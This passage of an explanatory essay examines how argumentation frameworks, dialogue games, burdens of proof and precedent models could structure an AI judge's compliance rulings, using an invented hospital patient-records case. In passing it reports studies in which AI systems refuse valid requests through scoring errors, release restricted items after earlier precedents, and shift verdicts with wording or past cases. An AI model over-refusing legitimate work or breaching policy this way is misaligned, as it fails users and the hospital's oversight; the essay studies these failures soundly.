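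In *Philosophical reflections on Argument Strength and Gradual Acceptability*, Prakken distinguishes three kinds of strength. Logical strength is how well the premises and the other available arguments support the conclusion. Dialectical strength is how well an argument has survived, or could survive, a critical discussion. Rhetorical strength is its power to persuade an audience. These can conflict. For example, a lawyer who answers an objection before anyone raises it may be more persuasive but also gives the other side more to attack. Prakken doubts that one number should combine all three, and thinks anyone who tries should at least define each separately first. Rhetorical strength should not count in a compliance ruling.

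Prakken also objects that many QBAFs treat single statements as arguments. Reasons for and against a statement can sensibly be weighed, but a premise is part of an argument, and the argument normally fails if the premise does. Suppose a model splits C into two nodes, with "the approval is fourteen months old" supporting "the approval has lapsed", which has a base score of 0.5. The researcher then proves that the date was a typing error, and the supporting node drops to 0. Under DF-QuAD, "the approval has lapsed" keeps its 0.5, although nothing now supports it. With B as a support, K finishes at 0.325 instead of 0.55, and the assistant refuses a valid request.

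### Are the models' scores any good?

Freedman and colleagues judged the models' scores by whether the final answers were correct. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, because they expected people to disagree widely about how strong an argument is. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) used the same test in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* to compare simply asking the model for a score with three more elaborate methods.

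Semantic entropy, eccentricity and LUQ all measure how much ten samples from the model agree. Semantic entropy groups samples with the same meaning and measures how spread out the samples are across the groups. Eccentricity measures how far the samples lie from their common centre, and LUQ checks how often they entail or contradict one another.

Asking the model directly was the most accurate method in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings (including one tie), and it was never significantly worse than the best method. With GPT-4o mini and the claim starting at 0.5, it reached 64% to 76% accuracy, while eccentricity reached 50% to 55%, close to guessing. This is not very surprising, because agreement between samples shows that a model keeps giving similar answers, which it can also do when it is wrong or when the argument is irrelevant. The comparison was also somewhat unfair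 to the sampling methods, because the researchers had to convert those methods' raw outputs to a scale from 0 to 1 and thought the conversion probably hurt their performance.

Even the best of the four methods can give unreliable scores. Zhou and colleagues also report Brier scores, the average squared gap between the final strength and the truth, where lower is better. A system that always answered 0.5 would score 0.25. With prompted scores, ArgLLMs did worse than this baseline in 11 of the 36 combinations, all with the two smaller open models. GPT-4o mini always beat it, with scores from 0.135 to 0.225. Stronger models may well do better, but a final strength of 0.9 shouldn't be read as a 90% chance of being right unless someone has checked it on similar cases.

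### Rules that should not bend

Suppose the hospital wants its rule on sealed records to be absolute. Argument P, that the patient sealed the records, attacks K. If P has a strength of 1, the arguments supporting K can at best match it, so under DF-QuAD K never rises above its base score. If that score is 0.5, the assistant always refuses.

This protection is easy to lose. Suppose a model gives P a score of 0.95 because it is 95% sure that the seal applies to this file. The other side offers four reasons at 0.6 each: the study is valuable, the researcher is careful, the storage is encrypted and the patient would probably agree. None of them is an exception in the policy, but together they reach 0.974, which raises K to 0.512, and the disclosure is judged compliant. Raising K's base score to 0.8 solved the problem with the exemption, but it makes this problem worse, because a single supporter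 at 0.7 would then bring K to 0.56 even with P at 1. A designer who uses the higher base score should therefore not allow anything to support K directly.

Other semantics are even less suitable. Some satisfy a principle that Amgoud and colleagues call resilience, under which an attack can weaken an argument but never reduce its strength to zero. They treat the principle as optional and justify it with debates on issues such as capital punishment, where no formal rule can settle the matter. A safety policy is meant to supply such rules. Under one semantics they propose, an argument never loses more than half its base score, so a claim of compliance that started at 1 could not fall below 0.5 even if the conduct in question broke every rule in the policy.

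The calculation wrongly used 0.95, a degree of certainty about a fact, as the weight of a rule. It would be safer for the hospital to decide how sure the assistant must be that a file is *not* sealed, use a score to check whether the assistant meets that threshold, and then apply the rule without weighing anything against it. Numbers are better suited to the parts of a policy that require weighing, such as whether an applicant had a reasonable excuse for being late.

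A numerical score can hide a gap in the policy. When the emergency doctor asks for the sealed records of an unconscious patient, the grounded extension leaves the case undecided because nobody has ranked the two rules. If a QBAF counts the emergency as a support of strength 0.81 and the seal as an attack of strength 0.80, K gets a score of 0.505, and the assistant hands over the records. A hospital that uses such scores should have a person decide cases this close to the threshold.

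## Permitted moves, critical questions and burdens of proof

The remark that the ethics board would surely renew the researcher's approval reversed the ruling because of one mistaken arrow, and a generous base score could also give it too much weight. Both problems begin with admitting the remark to the graph. Researchers in AI and law therefore also model the dispute itself, with rules for what each side may say, what it must answer and who loses if an issue stays unresolved.

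### The rules of a dispute

A *dialogue game* specifies the moves that players can make, usually to claim something, challenge it, argue for it, concede it or retract it. Reply rules determine which moves can answer which. A record of commitments lists what each player has claimed or conceded and not withdrawn. Further rules determine when the game ends and who has won. *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006) reviews games in which players try to resolve a difference of opinion by persuading each other. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, the philosopher Charles Hamblin proposed in 1970 that such games could explain fallacies. A fallacy would be a move that the rules forbid, and the rule it broke would show what was wrong with it.

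*The Pleadings Game* (Gordon, 1993) models the stage of a lawsuit before trial, when the two sides establish what they disagree about. Each side's statements are recorded as open, conceded or denied. Players may not contradict themselves or deny what follows from their own claims. A player who accepts a rule must accept it in every case that meets its conditions. A player may argue for a claim only if the other side has denied it and it is still relevant to the dispute. Each statement gets at most one reply, and the game ends when no relevant statement remains unanswered.

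In Gordon's example, two lenders dispute who gets paid first from the sale of an oil tanker. They end up disagreeing about two facts, about whether a ship counts as "goods", and about whether a newer state law or an older federal one takes priority. The game leaves these issues for the court. Its program holds players only to the consequences of their claims that a limited logic can compute, so it could still miss a subtle contradiction.

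Prakken's protocol, which Bench-Capon and colleagues also describe, keeps track of who is winning. Every reply either attacks an earlier move or surrenders to it:

| Move | Replies that attack it | Replies that surrender to it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim φ | Ask why φ | Concede φ |
| Ask why φ | Argue for φ from premises S | Retract φ |
| Argue for φ from premises S | Ask why one of the premises holds, or give an argument that defeats this one | Concede φ or one of the premises |

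A move is "in" if the other side has surrendered to it or if every attack on it is "out". It is "out" if some attack on it is "in". The player who opened the dispute is winning whenever the opening claim is "in". Players may return to an earlier move and try a different reply, but every attack must be relevant. An attack is relevant if making its target "out" would mean the attacker is winning.

### The patient records as a game

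Suppose a reviewer alleges that the hospital's assistant broke the policy, and a defender argues that it complied.

| | Move | Replies to | Who is winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer claims that the disclosure does not comply | – | Reviewer |
| 2 | The defender asks why | 1 | Defender |
| 3 | The reviewer argues A: the records identify patients, so Rule 1 forbids the disclosure | 2 | Reviewer |
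| 4 | The defender argues B: the researcher has ethics approval, so Rule 1 does not apply | 3 | Defender |
| 5 | The reviewer argues C: the approval is fourteen months old, so Rule 2 does not apply | 4 | Reviewer |
| 6 | The defender argues that the board would surely renew the approval | 5 | **Rejected** |
| 7 | The defender asks why the approval is fourteen months old | 5 | Defender |
| 8 | The reviewer argues that the board's letter carries that date | 7 | Reviewer |
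| 9 | The defender concedes the approval's age | 8 | Reviewer |

The protocol rejects move 6 because an argument in reply to C has to defeat C. Such an argument could defeat C by showing that the approval is more recent or that Rule 3 does not apply, but an expected renewal shows neither. If the policy had a rule extending approvals that are awaiting renewal, the protocol could accept a similar argument.

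The defender can still go back to move 3 and ask why the records identify patients. If it concedes that too and has no other argument, the reviewer has won. Because of move 9, the defender can't argue later that the approval is recent unless it first retracts its concession.

The rules for "in" and "out" would not stop the defender from repeating B. If the defender repeated B in reply to move 3, the copy would be an unanswered attack, and the defender would be ahead until the reviewer repeated C. Gordon's limit of one reply per statement prevents this. Any protocol for language models needs a similar rule, since a model can repeat itself very easily.

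A program can enforce these rules only if it can recognise what kind of move each sentence is. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used a language model for this in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*. They ran 192 debates on government intervention in Britain under a version of Prakken's protocol, with 13 students and nine systems built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. People who compared excerpts ranked all nine systems above every student for persuasiveness. But in the ranking by debates won, a student came first, and the two systems rated most persuasive came thirteenth and fourteenth out of 22.

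A debater lost only by conceding the opponent's main claim or retracting its own, and each model decided for itself whether it had done so. The ranking by wins therefore partly measures how readily a debater concedes or retracts, and it doesn't establish that the protocol rewards sound arguments over polished ones. Prakken's "in" and "out" rules avoid this problem because nobody has to admit defeat. Robinson and colleagues also did not test whether the differences between the two rankings could be due to chance.

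Someone also has to keep the record of commitments. In *Elenchus* (2026), one language model questions a person and keeps the public record. The model can propose that two of the person's commitments conflict, but the system records the conflict only if the person accepts it. That suits a cooperative conversation, but in a dispute the losing side would have a reason to reject every conflict. Prakken's later model of adjudication adds a neutral third party, who decides the case at the end and can also rule during the argument on which evidence to admit and which side has the burden of proof.

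### Questions that fit the argument

An argument scheme lists the weak points of a common type of argument as critical questions, which helps a player who may ask "why?" decide what is worth asking. The philosopher Douglas Walton developed the approach in the 1990s and published a catalogue of schemes with Chris Reed and Fabrizio Macagno in 2008.

Appeals to experts are common in policy disputes. In the scheme, a source is an expert in some field and asserts something within that field, so it is plausibly true. Suppose the requested records contain no names but do include birth dates, postcodes and rare diagnoses. The defender cites the hospital's privacy officer, who says that such records do not identify patients. Bench-Capon and colleagues list six critical questions for this scheme, which the reviewer could ask as follows:

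| Question | In this case |
|---|---|
| Expertise | How much does she know about privacy? |
| Field | Does she know how people re-identify records, or only data-protection law? |
| Opinion | Was she talking about these records, or about ones without birth dates? |
| Trustworthiness | Does she have a stake in the study? |
| Consistency | Do other experts agree? |
| Evidence | Has she tested whether the records can be matched to people? |

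The answers affect the argument in different ways. If the officer knows only the law, her statement gives no reason to believe the records are anonymous, which undercuts the argument. If another expert disagrees with her, the two arguments rebut each other, and the judge needs a reason to prefer one of them.

In an argument from consequences, a debater claims that someone should take an action because it would have good results, or should not take it because it would have bad ones. Prakken (2006), in *AI & Law, Logic and Argument Schemes*, gives critical questions such as whether the results really are good and whether there is a better way to achieve them. The other side can also use the scheme in reverse by pointing to bad results of the same action.

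Suppose the defender argues that the disclosure would speed up the search for a treatment. Even if this argument survives every critical question, it shows only that the assistant *should* disclose the records. It doesn't show that the disclosure *complies* with Rule 1, which has no exception for useful research. Consequences are more relevant when a term is vague. Prakken's example is whether "personal data" in a Dutch law includes email addresses. Including them would allow legal measures against spam but could also overload the courts with lawsuits. The hospital could weigh similar considerations when deciding what "identify" means. A protocol could therefore accept arguments from consequences about the meaning of a vague term but reject them as reasons to set aside a clear rule.

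Some critical questions test a premise of the argument and others point to possible exceptions, which determines who bears the burden of proof. If the officer's field of expertise is a premise, the defender must support it when the reviewer asks, but if bias is an exception, the reviewer must give some reason to suspect it. Without this division, a reviewer could stall any argument by asking one question after another.

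### Which faults a protocol can catch

| Fault | Example | What the protocol can do |
|---|---|---|
| The move is badly formed | The defender repeats B, or offers the expected renewal as an answer to C | Reject the move |
| The argument fails a critical question | The privacy officer is an expert only in contract law | Let the reviewer ask, and require an answer |
| The argument is well formed but has a false premise | Someone forged the date on the approval letter | Let the reviewer challenge the date |

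A program can detect a badly formed move by comparing it with the record, provided the translation into formal moves is right. It cannot detect the other two faults without information from outside the dispute. If the reviewer never asks about the officer's field, her opinion stands. A forged letter may go undetected even when it is challenged directly, because the letter is the evidence for its own date. Someone would have to check with the ethics board to expose it.

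A system could at least identify the scheme behind each argument and ask the critical questions automatically. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested language models this way, though on moral dilemmas rather than policies.

### Can models answer critical questions?

The researchers gave nine models 200 dilemmas with no clearly preferable action. Their procedure had four steps:

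1. The model gave a verdict and a justification. The researchers also collected the reasoning that came before the verdict, where they could.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main argument scheme in each text, usually from a list of thirteen, and adapted its critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The original model answered the questions.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 separately scored the whole defence on whether its claims were acceptable, whether they were relevant, and whether they gave sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

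This produced 3,389 defences, each scored by both judges. Most models defended themselves fairly well, with average scores from 0.71 to 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 means partly meeting a criterion. The judges found a failure on at least one criterion in 18.2% of their assessments. The rate was 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 50.6% for Llama 3.3, and between 1.0% and 12.8% for the other seven models. Defences usually failed because the answers gave too little support to the original conclusion. Hardly any were irrelevant.

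In 89.6% of cases, the two judges agreed on whether a defence had failed, and a person settled the rest. Two judges who each failed 18% of defences at random would agree about 70% of the time, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Some of Llama's failures came from a formatting problem that led the judges to score the wrong text. Claude judged its own defences, but its result is harder to dismiss because GPT-5.4 found insufficient support in them at about the same rate.

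It is less clear that Claude's defences were bad. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but used words such as "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often. Only 2.1% of the assessments found that a defence had contradicted or abandoned the original argument. More often, the model qualified its position under questioning, which lowered its score. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't separate a justified concession from an evasive one. This would be a serious flaw in a compliance dispute, where a defender that admits the approval has lapsed helps the judge. Penalising that admission would train defenders not to concede such points.

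Each model compared also switched schemes between its earlier reasoning and the justification it presented in at least 20% of dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. An auditor who saw only the justifications would overestimate how much the models relied on consequences. But one model identified all the schemes, so some of these switches could be inconsistent labelling.

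The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the study could not test whether critical questions lead to better rulings. The judges also scored the answers directly, without a formal procedure for deciding which arguments to accept.

### When the evidence runs out

Leenes, in *Burden of Proof in Dialogue Games and Dutch Civil Procedure*, criticised legal dialogue games as too simple, including in how they divide the burden of proof. A burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence does not settle an issue. Prakken and Sartor, in *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof*, distinguish three burdens that lawyers often confuse:

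- The *burden of production* requires a side to offer some evidence on an issue. The amount can be small, but a side that offers too little loses the issue without further argument.
- The *burden of persuasion* requires a side to prove a statement to a set standard by the end of the case. If the judge is still in doubt, that side loses the issue.
- The *tactical burden* falls on whichever side would probably lose if the dispute stopped now.

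The law assigns the first two burdens and they stay fixed, but the tactical burden can shift with every argument. In the patient-records game, it falls on whoever is not winning, so it moves to the defender after move 5 and to the reviewer after move 7.

The burden of production and the burden of persuasion can fall on different sides. In a murder trial, the defence must produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the killing was not in self-defence. In a civil dispute over a contract, a defendant who claims to have been insane when accepting the offer has both burdens, so the contract stands if the evidence of insanity is evenly balanced.

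Dung's semantics alone can't produce that result. The arguments for and against insanity defeat each other, so the grounded extension is empty and the contract is undecided, as with the emergency doctor's request for sealed records. The legal outcome is still definite, because the defendant had to remove the doubt and did not. To handle this, Prakken changed the argument game in 2001 so that a player may have to remove doubt about one statement but only raise it about another.

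The Carneades system, which Gordon and others developed in the 2000s, abandons Dung's approach and gives each statement its own standard of proof. People assign weights to the arguments and choose the thresholds α, β and γ. Bench-Capon and colleagues give three of the standards:

- *Preponderance of the evidence*: some argument for the statement weighs more than every argument against it.
- *Clear and convincing evidence*: in addition, that argument weighs more than α, and its lead over the strongest opposing argument is more than β.
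- *Beyond reasonable doubt*: in addition, the strongest opposing argument weighs less than γ.

Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and γ is 0.2. If the argument that the researcher's approval is current weighs 0.7 and the argument that it has lapsed weighs 0.3, the claim that the approval is current meets the "clear and convincing evidence" standard but not the "beyond reasonable doubt" standard. The weights have the same weakness as base scores, because someone has to choose them.

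Prakken and Sartor object that a standard of proof means little until someone has assigned the burden of proof. With these weights, nobody has proved beyond reasonable doubt either that the approval is current or that it has lapsed, so the ruling depends on which claim needed proof.

### An approval with no date

Now suppose the researcher has ethics approval but the file doesn't show when the board gave it. Arguments A and B are still available, but C applies only if the approval is over a year old, and nobody knows whether it is.

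Neither side can show whether the approval is less than a year old, so the outcome depends on which side has the burden of proof. If the side alleging a breach must show that the approval has lapsed, C fails, B defeats A, and the disclosure complies. If the side claiming the exemption must show that the approval is less than a year old, the exemption fails, A stands, and the disclosure does not comply.

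The hospital could also split the burden, as in the murder trial. The side alleging a breach would have to produce some evidence that the approval had lapsed, and the side claiming the exemption would then have to prove that the approval was current. The table compares the three allocations.

| Evidence about the date | Burden on the side alleging a breach | Burden on the side claiming the exemption | Split burden |
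|---|---|---|---|
| None | Complies | Does not comply | Complies |
| One file says ten months, an equally reliable one says fourteen | Complies | Does not comply | Does not comply |
| Clearly ten months | Complies | Complies | Complies |
| Clearly fourteen months | Does not comply | Does not comply | Does not comply |

The wording of a policy can assign the burden of proof without anyone noticing. In civil law, the side making a claim usually has to prove the facts that the rule requires, and the other side has to prove any exception. The hospital's Rule 3 reads like an exception to Rule 2, so the side alleging a breach would have to prove that Rule 3 applies. The hospital could instead merge the two rules into one that exempts "researchers whose ethics approval is less than a year old". That would give almost the same rulings when all the facts are known, but the researcher would have to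 prove the date of the approval. A language model that translates the policy into formal rules could make this change while appearing only to tidy the wording.

### Who should have the burden in a safety ruling?

The main reason to put the burden of proof on the side claiming an exemption is that this side usually has the evidence. The researcher can find the approval letter more easily than a reviewer can prove that no current approval exists. Claiming an exemption also takes no effort, so if the assistant accepts undated approvals, people whose approvals have lapsed will learn to leave out the date. When a reviewer checks an agent's actions afterwards, this allocation also gives the agent's developers a reason to have the agent check and record the approval date before acting.

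The cost is that the assistant refuses people who did nothing wrong. Suppose 1,000 researchers submit undated approvals, of which 50 have lapsed. Putting the burden on the researchers prevents 50 breaches but blocks 950 legitimate requests, at least until those researchers find their letters. If *p* is the probability that an approval has lapsed, *H* the harm from a wrongful disclosure and *R* the cost of a wrongful refusal, refusing is better on average when

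*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *R*

With *p* at 5%, a wrongful disclosure has to be more than 19 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That is plausible for medical records, especially if the researcher only has to send a dated letter and try again. It is much less plausible when someone who says they are a nurse asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a common drug. Many nurses have no practical way to prove their profession to a chatbot, so the refusal would be final, and the answer is probably in a reference book. In that case, the side alleging a breach should have to show some sign of bad intent.

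A presumption can make a strict rule easier to satisfy. In law, a presumption requires the judge to draw a particular conclusion from a proven fact unless someone rebuts it. For example, the law presumes that a person who possesses something in good faith owns it. The hospital could presume that an approval is current if the ethics board's register lists the study as active. The researcher would still have the burden of proof but could usually meet it without the letter.

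The best way to assign the burden of proof depends on the rule, and a policy should state who bears it for each exemption. For patient records, it should be the researcher, because the harm can't be undone and the researcher can easily supply the missing fact. The standard of proof should also depend on the stakes. A dated letter may be enough for a few records but not for the hospital's whole database.

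### Recording what is missing

*TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026) proposes a record format that would show what evidence a claim lacks. For each claim, the record lists the type of reasoning needed, the evidence, the warrants (the assumptions that connect the evidence to the claim), the tests passed or failed, what is missing, and the verdict. An AI system that follows this scheme must write a record with a verdict before it stores a memory or approves a plan. In the hospital case, the record would list the approval's date as missing evidence, and an assistant that hadn't yet acted could ask for the date and put off the disclosure until it had an answer.

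The main example is a plan for a flood rescue. A model predicts with high confidence that the plan will succeed, but other scores show that the situation is unlike the data behind the prediction. The system defers the decision and requests a drone observation. It then adds a revised claim to the record without deleting the old one, and approves a different route.

Chang and Chang invented this example to illustrate the format, and they have not tested whether TRACE improves decisions. They specify a benchmark for future work, which would compare their eight-stage method of writing records with a method that writes each record in one pass. The comparison matters because a language model could fill in every field and still get the warrant wrong. They acknowledge that the record does not make the underlying model more correct.

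## Deciding similar cases alike

If the hospital puts the burden of proof on one researcher with an undated approval, it should do the same for every other researcher with an undated approval. A judge can fail at this by ruling differently when it is given the same case twice, when someone rewords the case or the policy without changing the meaning, or when two separate cases share every feature that matters under the policy.

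### Repetition and rewording

Setting a model's temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness from its output, but some variation remains. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this setting cut the rate at which verdicts flipped on repetition from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. One explanation, given in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), is that a cloud service may send identical requests to different machines that round numbers slightly differently.

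Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, separated this noise from the effect of wording. They gave five model judges records of agents' actions and a safety policy, then rewrote the policy in ways that three people had certified as equivalent. Repeating the same prompt at temperature 0 changed between 0.7% and 6.8% of verdicts, depending on the model. Moving the exceptions from the individual rules to a section at the front changed up to 9.1% more. For the largest judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, repetition alone changed 6.3% of verdicts, and rewriting the policy changed no more than that.

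In Weng and colleagues' study, replacing a strict policy with a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe. This result casts doubt on their conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless rewording as to real changes in a policy. Still, rewording could matter for the hospital's policy because it depends heavily on exceptions.

A fixed semantics solves none of these problems if a language model writes a new graph for every case, because it may write different graphs for the same case. The model might include argument C, that the approval has lapsed, on one run but overlook Rule 3 on the next, and the result would then be that the disclosure complies.

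### Showing the judge its past rulings

An obvious remedy is to retrieve similar past cases and show them to the judge alongside the policy. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on refund, warranty and claim requests under nine public policies. In one request, a guest wanted a refund from Airbnb because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. The policy covered advertised amenities that didn't work but not minor inconveniences. When shown no past cases, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six runs.

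The researchers then added three past cases that resembled this one but deserved denial. In one of them, the guests had used up the hot water by leaving the tap running for an hour. The model never approved the new request when all three cases were recorded as denied, but approved it every time when they were wrongly recorded as approved.

Across 65 close requests, changing only the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Adding a warning that the records might be wrong and that decisions should follow the written criteria reduced the effect to 22 points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna also tended to follow the recorded decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the largest models tested, did not.

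Past cases influenced the models even when the decisions were left out. Approval rates for all six Claude and GPT models were 13 to 41 points lower when the past cases deserved approval than when they deserved denial. For example, ten minutes of hot water may seem like a minor inconvenience compared with another guest having no water at all. On requests that people had also judged, showing Opus and Sol correctly decided past cases lowered their agreement with the human answers by 20 and 15 points, respectively. Yao and colleagues chose requests that DeepSeek decided both ways, so the effects on ordinary cases are probably smaller.

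A model's own correct decisions can mislead it too. *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents* (2026) studies models that work through a queue of items and must hold back the restricted ones. After correctly releasing an item that resembled a restricted one, every model tested became more likely to release the restricted item. The proposed explanation is that the model treats its earlier release as a precedent and doesn't read the new item's status.

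These models lack a reliable way to check whether a past case differs from the new one in a way that matters. Researchers in AI and law have been formalizing that check since the 1980s.

### From factors to binding precedents

HYPO, the trade-secrets program from the 1980s, described each case by *dimensions*, such as how many outsiders had learned the secret. According to Bench-Capon and colleagues, HYPO arranged past cases by the dimensions they shared with the new one, to find the closest precedent for each side. *Distinguishing* a precedent means pointing to a difference that weakens the comparison. If the owner of a secret had told seven outsiders, a precedent in which the owner had told 150 would only weakly support the defendant.

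Its successor CATO, built in the 1990s to teach law students, instead used *factors*, which are facts that are either present or absent and favour one side. CATO also grouped related factors, so a student could argue that a difference between two cases was unimportant. For example, if the new case lacked a helpful factor from the precedent, a related factor might take its place. Neither program computed which side should win.

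The common law develops through past decisions, which constrain later courts but still let them respond to new circumstances. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty (2025) examines when earlier decisions leave a later court no choice. He argues that courts are best understood as building a shared ranking of reasons, one case at a time, rather than as making and amending rules.

Prakken, in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint*, sets out the definitions. Let W be the factors that favoured the winning side in a past case and L the factors that favoured the losing side. The ruling shows that W outweighed L. Adding factors to W or removing some from L would only have made the winning side stronger, so the ruling establishes a whole family of priorities:

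L′ < W′ whenever L′ ⊆ L and W′ ⊇ W

A past ruling therefore binds any new case that has every factor in W and no opposing factor outside L. Otherwise, the judge may distinguish the precedent and rule either way, but no ruling may reverse a priority that an earlier one established.

### Three requests for records without names

Suppose the hospital has twice had to decide whether records without names still identify patients. A third request now arrives.

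| Request | Factors for "identifies" | Factors for "does not identify" | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Birth dates, rare diagnoses | No names, no treatment dates | Identifies |
| Second | Postcodes | No names, records stay on a hospital computer | Does not identify |
| Third | Birth dates, rare diagnoses, postcodes | No names | ? |

The first ruling binds the third request. The third set of records again includes birth dates and rare diagnoses, the two factors that favoured "identifies", along with postcodes. It also includes treatment dates, which make identification easier. The only opposing factor, the absence of names, was already present in the first request. Ruling that the third set does not identify patients would mean that the absence of names outweighs birth dates, rare diagnoses and postcodes together, and the first ruling implies the opposite.

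The researcher might cite the second ruling, but the reviewer can distinguish it because the records in that case had no birth dates or rare diagnoses and never left the hospital's computer.

If the third set of records also stays on a hospital computer, the first ruling no longer binds, because the first request had no such safeguard. The second ruling doesn't bind either, because of the birth dates and rare diagnoses. The judge can therefore rule either way without contradicting a precedent, and the new ruling will constrain later cases.

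How much a ruling binds depends on which factors W includes. In what Horty calls the *result model*, W contains every factor that favoured the outcome. In his *reason model*, it contains only the factors that the judge gave as the reason. If the reason given in the first ruling had been rare diagnoses alone, the ruling would also bind a request with rare diagnoses but no birth dates. A shorter reason binds more future cases, so a language model that left out a factor for brevity could commit the hospital to more than anyone intended.

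Factors also lose information about degree. A "rare" diagnosis could have three patients in the country or three hundred. For features that vary by degree, Prakken proposes a model in which people only have to specify which direction of change favours which side. If the hospital has ruled that a diagnosis shared by forty people identifies a patient, that ruling also binds an otherwise identical case where only three people share the diagnosis, without anyone having to define "rare".

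Precedents can also conflict. If another reviewer had ruled that records just like the third set do not identify patients, the reason model would count both outcomes as forced, which would not help a judge decide. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) resolves such conflicts using the date of each decision and the rank of the court. The hospital could similarly rank the ethics board's rulings above those of individual reviewers.

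### Past cases as arguments

Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning (AA-CBR) applies Dung's semantics to precedents. As *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (2021) notes, versions of it have helped to predict and explain which bills pass the British Parliament. It builds the graph as follows:

- Each past case is an argument for its outcome, and a default outcome with no factors is another argument.
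- A past case attacks one with the opposite outcome if it has all the other case's factors and at least one more, unless a case in between already makes the same attack. It can attack the default in the same way.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a factor it lacks.

If the grounded extension contains the default, the default is the ruling. Otherwise the ruling is the opposite.

In a credit card example from *Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), a bank rejected one applicant with a limited credit history and approved another who had a limited history and a low income but also a long employment record. A new applicant has a limited history and a good relationship with the bank. The new case attacks the approval, because this applicant has neither the low income nor the long employment record. The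 earlier rejection stands, and the bank rejects the new applicant whichever outcome is the default.

Unlike Horty's account, AA-CBR ignores which side a factor favours. In the hospital's third request, it would discard the first ruling because "no treatment dates" is missing from the new case, even though its absence strengthens the argument for identification. It would also discard the second ruling because the records no longer stay on a hospital computer, so only the default would remain.

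Both approaches normally require someone to list the factors in every past case. Fungwacharakorn and colleagues developed AAM-CBR to avoid this. It assigns a language-model agent to each past case, which stays as ordinary text. Each agent receives the new case's factors and decides whether those factors cover everything that mattered in its own case. If they do, the agent reports which of them its case contains. A program then builds the AA-CBR graph from the agents' answers. Agents with irrelevant cases reveal nothing about those cases, which helps protect privacy.

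The researchers tested this on 50 synthetic sets of credit-card applications. Each set had ten past cases and five new ones, and each new case had six to ten of the ten possible factors. The table shows some of the accuracy results with GPT-4o, first with "reject" as the default and then with "approve".

| Factors in the new case | Share of past cases that are relevant | AAM-CBR | One prompt, no procedure given | One prompt, procedure explained |
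|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6% | 0.24 / 0.46 | 0.54 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.54 |
| 8 | 25% | 0.74 / 0.66 | 0.46 / 0.62 | 0.52 / 0.48 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.18 / 0.80 | 0.28 / 0.44 |

Fungwacharakorn and colleagues conclude that formal reasoning becomes more important as the number of factors grows. But the language model's task, judging whether a past case is relevant, also becomes easier. A new case with all ten factors covers every past case, so an agent that always answers "relevant" makes no mistakes. When the new case has six factors, only about one past case in sixteen is relevant, and the agents too often said that theirs was relevant. In about half of the six-factor tests, no past case should have counted, and the right answer was the default.

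The reference answers also came from AA-CBR, so the test measures how well each method reproduces AA-CBR's decisions, not whether those decisions are good. Even when a past case was relevant, the models extracted the right factors only about 80% of the time. The two models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, are old, and newer ones may do better. But a model with that error rate could notice a rare diagnosis in one request and miss it in an equivalent one, and precedents would then apply to the two differently.

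### Building the arguments once

Another way to treat similar cases alike is to have them share the same arguments. Dejl, Williams and Toni, in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, present a system called ArgEval that works this way. They published it at the KR conference on knowledge representation in 2026. Before it sees any cases, a language model reads the policy documents and prepares general material in three steps:

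1. It lists the options that the documents discuss.
2. For each option, it writes arguments for and against, and gives each one a base score and a condition for when it applies.
3. It translates the conditions into a form that a program can check.

For each case, the model then only has to extract the relevant facts from the description. A program removes every argument whose condition is not met, along with anything that depends on it, and calculates each option's strength with DF-QuAD.

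Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour, using four clinical guidelines as the policy documents. One patient was 85 and had a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. Surgery started with a score of 0.5 and two supporting arguments. The program dropped both because they applied only if surgeons could remove the tumour safely. Two arguments against surgery remained, with scores of 0.88 and 0.70. Their combined strength was 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964, which reduced the score for surgery to about 0.02.

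In the hospital's policy, argument C would have the condition that the approval is more than a year old. The program would include C if the approval was fourteen months old and drop it if the approval was ten months old. Two requests with the same extracted facts would always get the same ruling. Rewording a request could still change the facts the model extracts, but not the arguments the model finds in the policy. The system would ignore any fact that no condition mentions. If nobody had written an argument about emergencies, a doctor's urgent request would get the same ruling as an otherwise identical routine one.

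### The glioblastoma test

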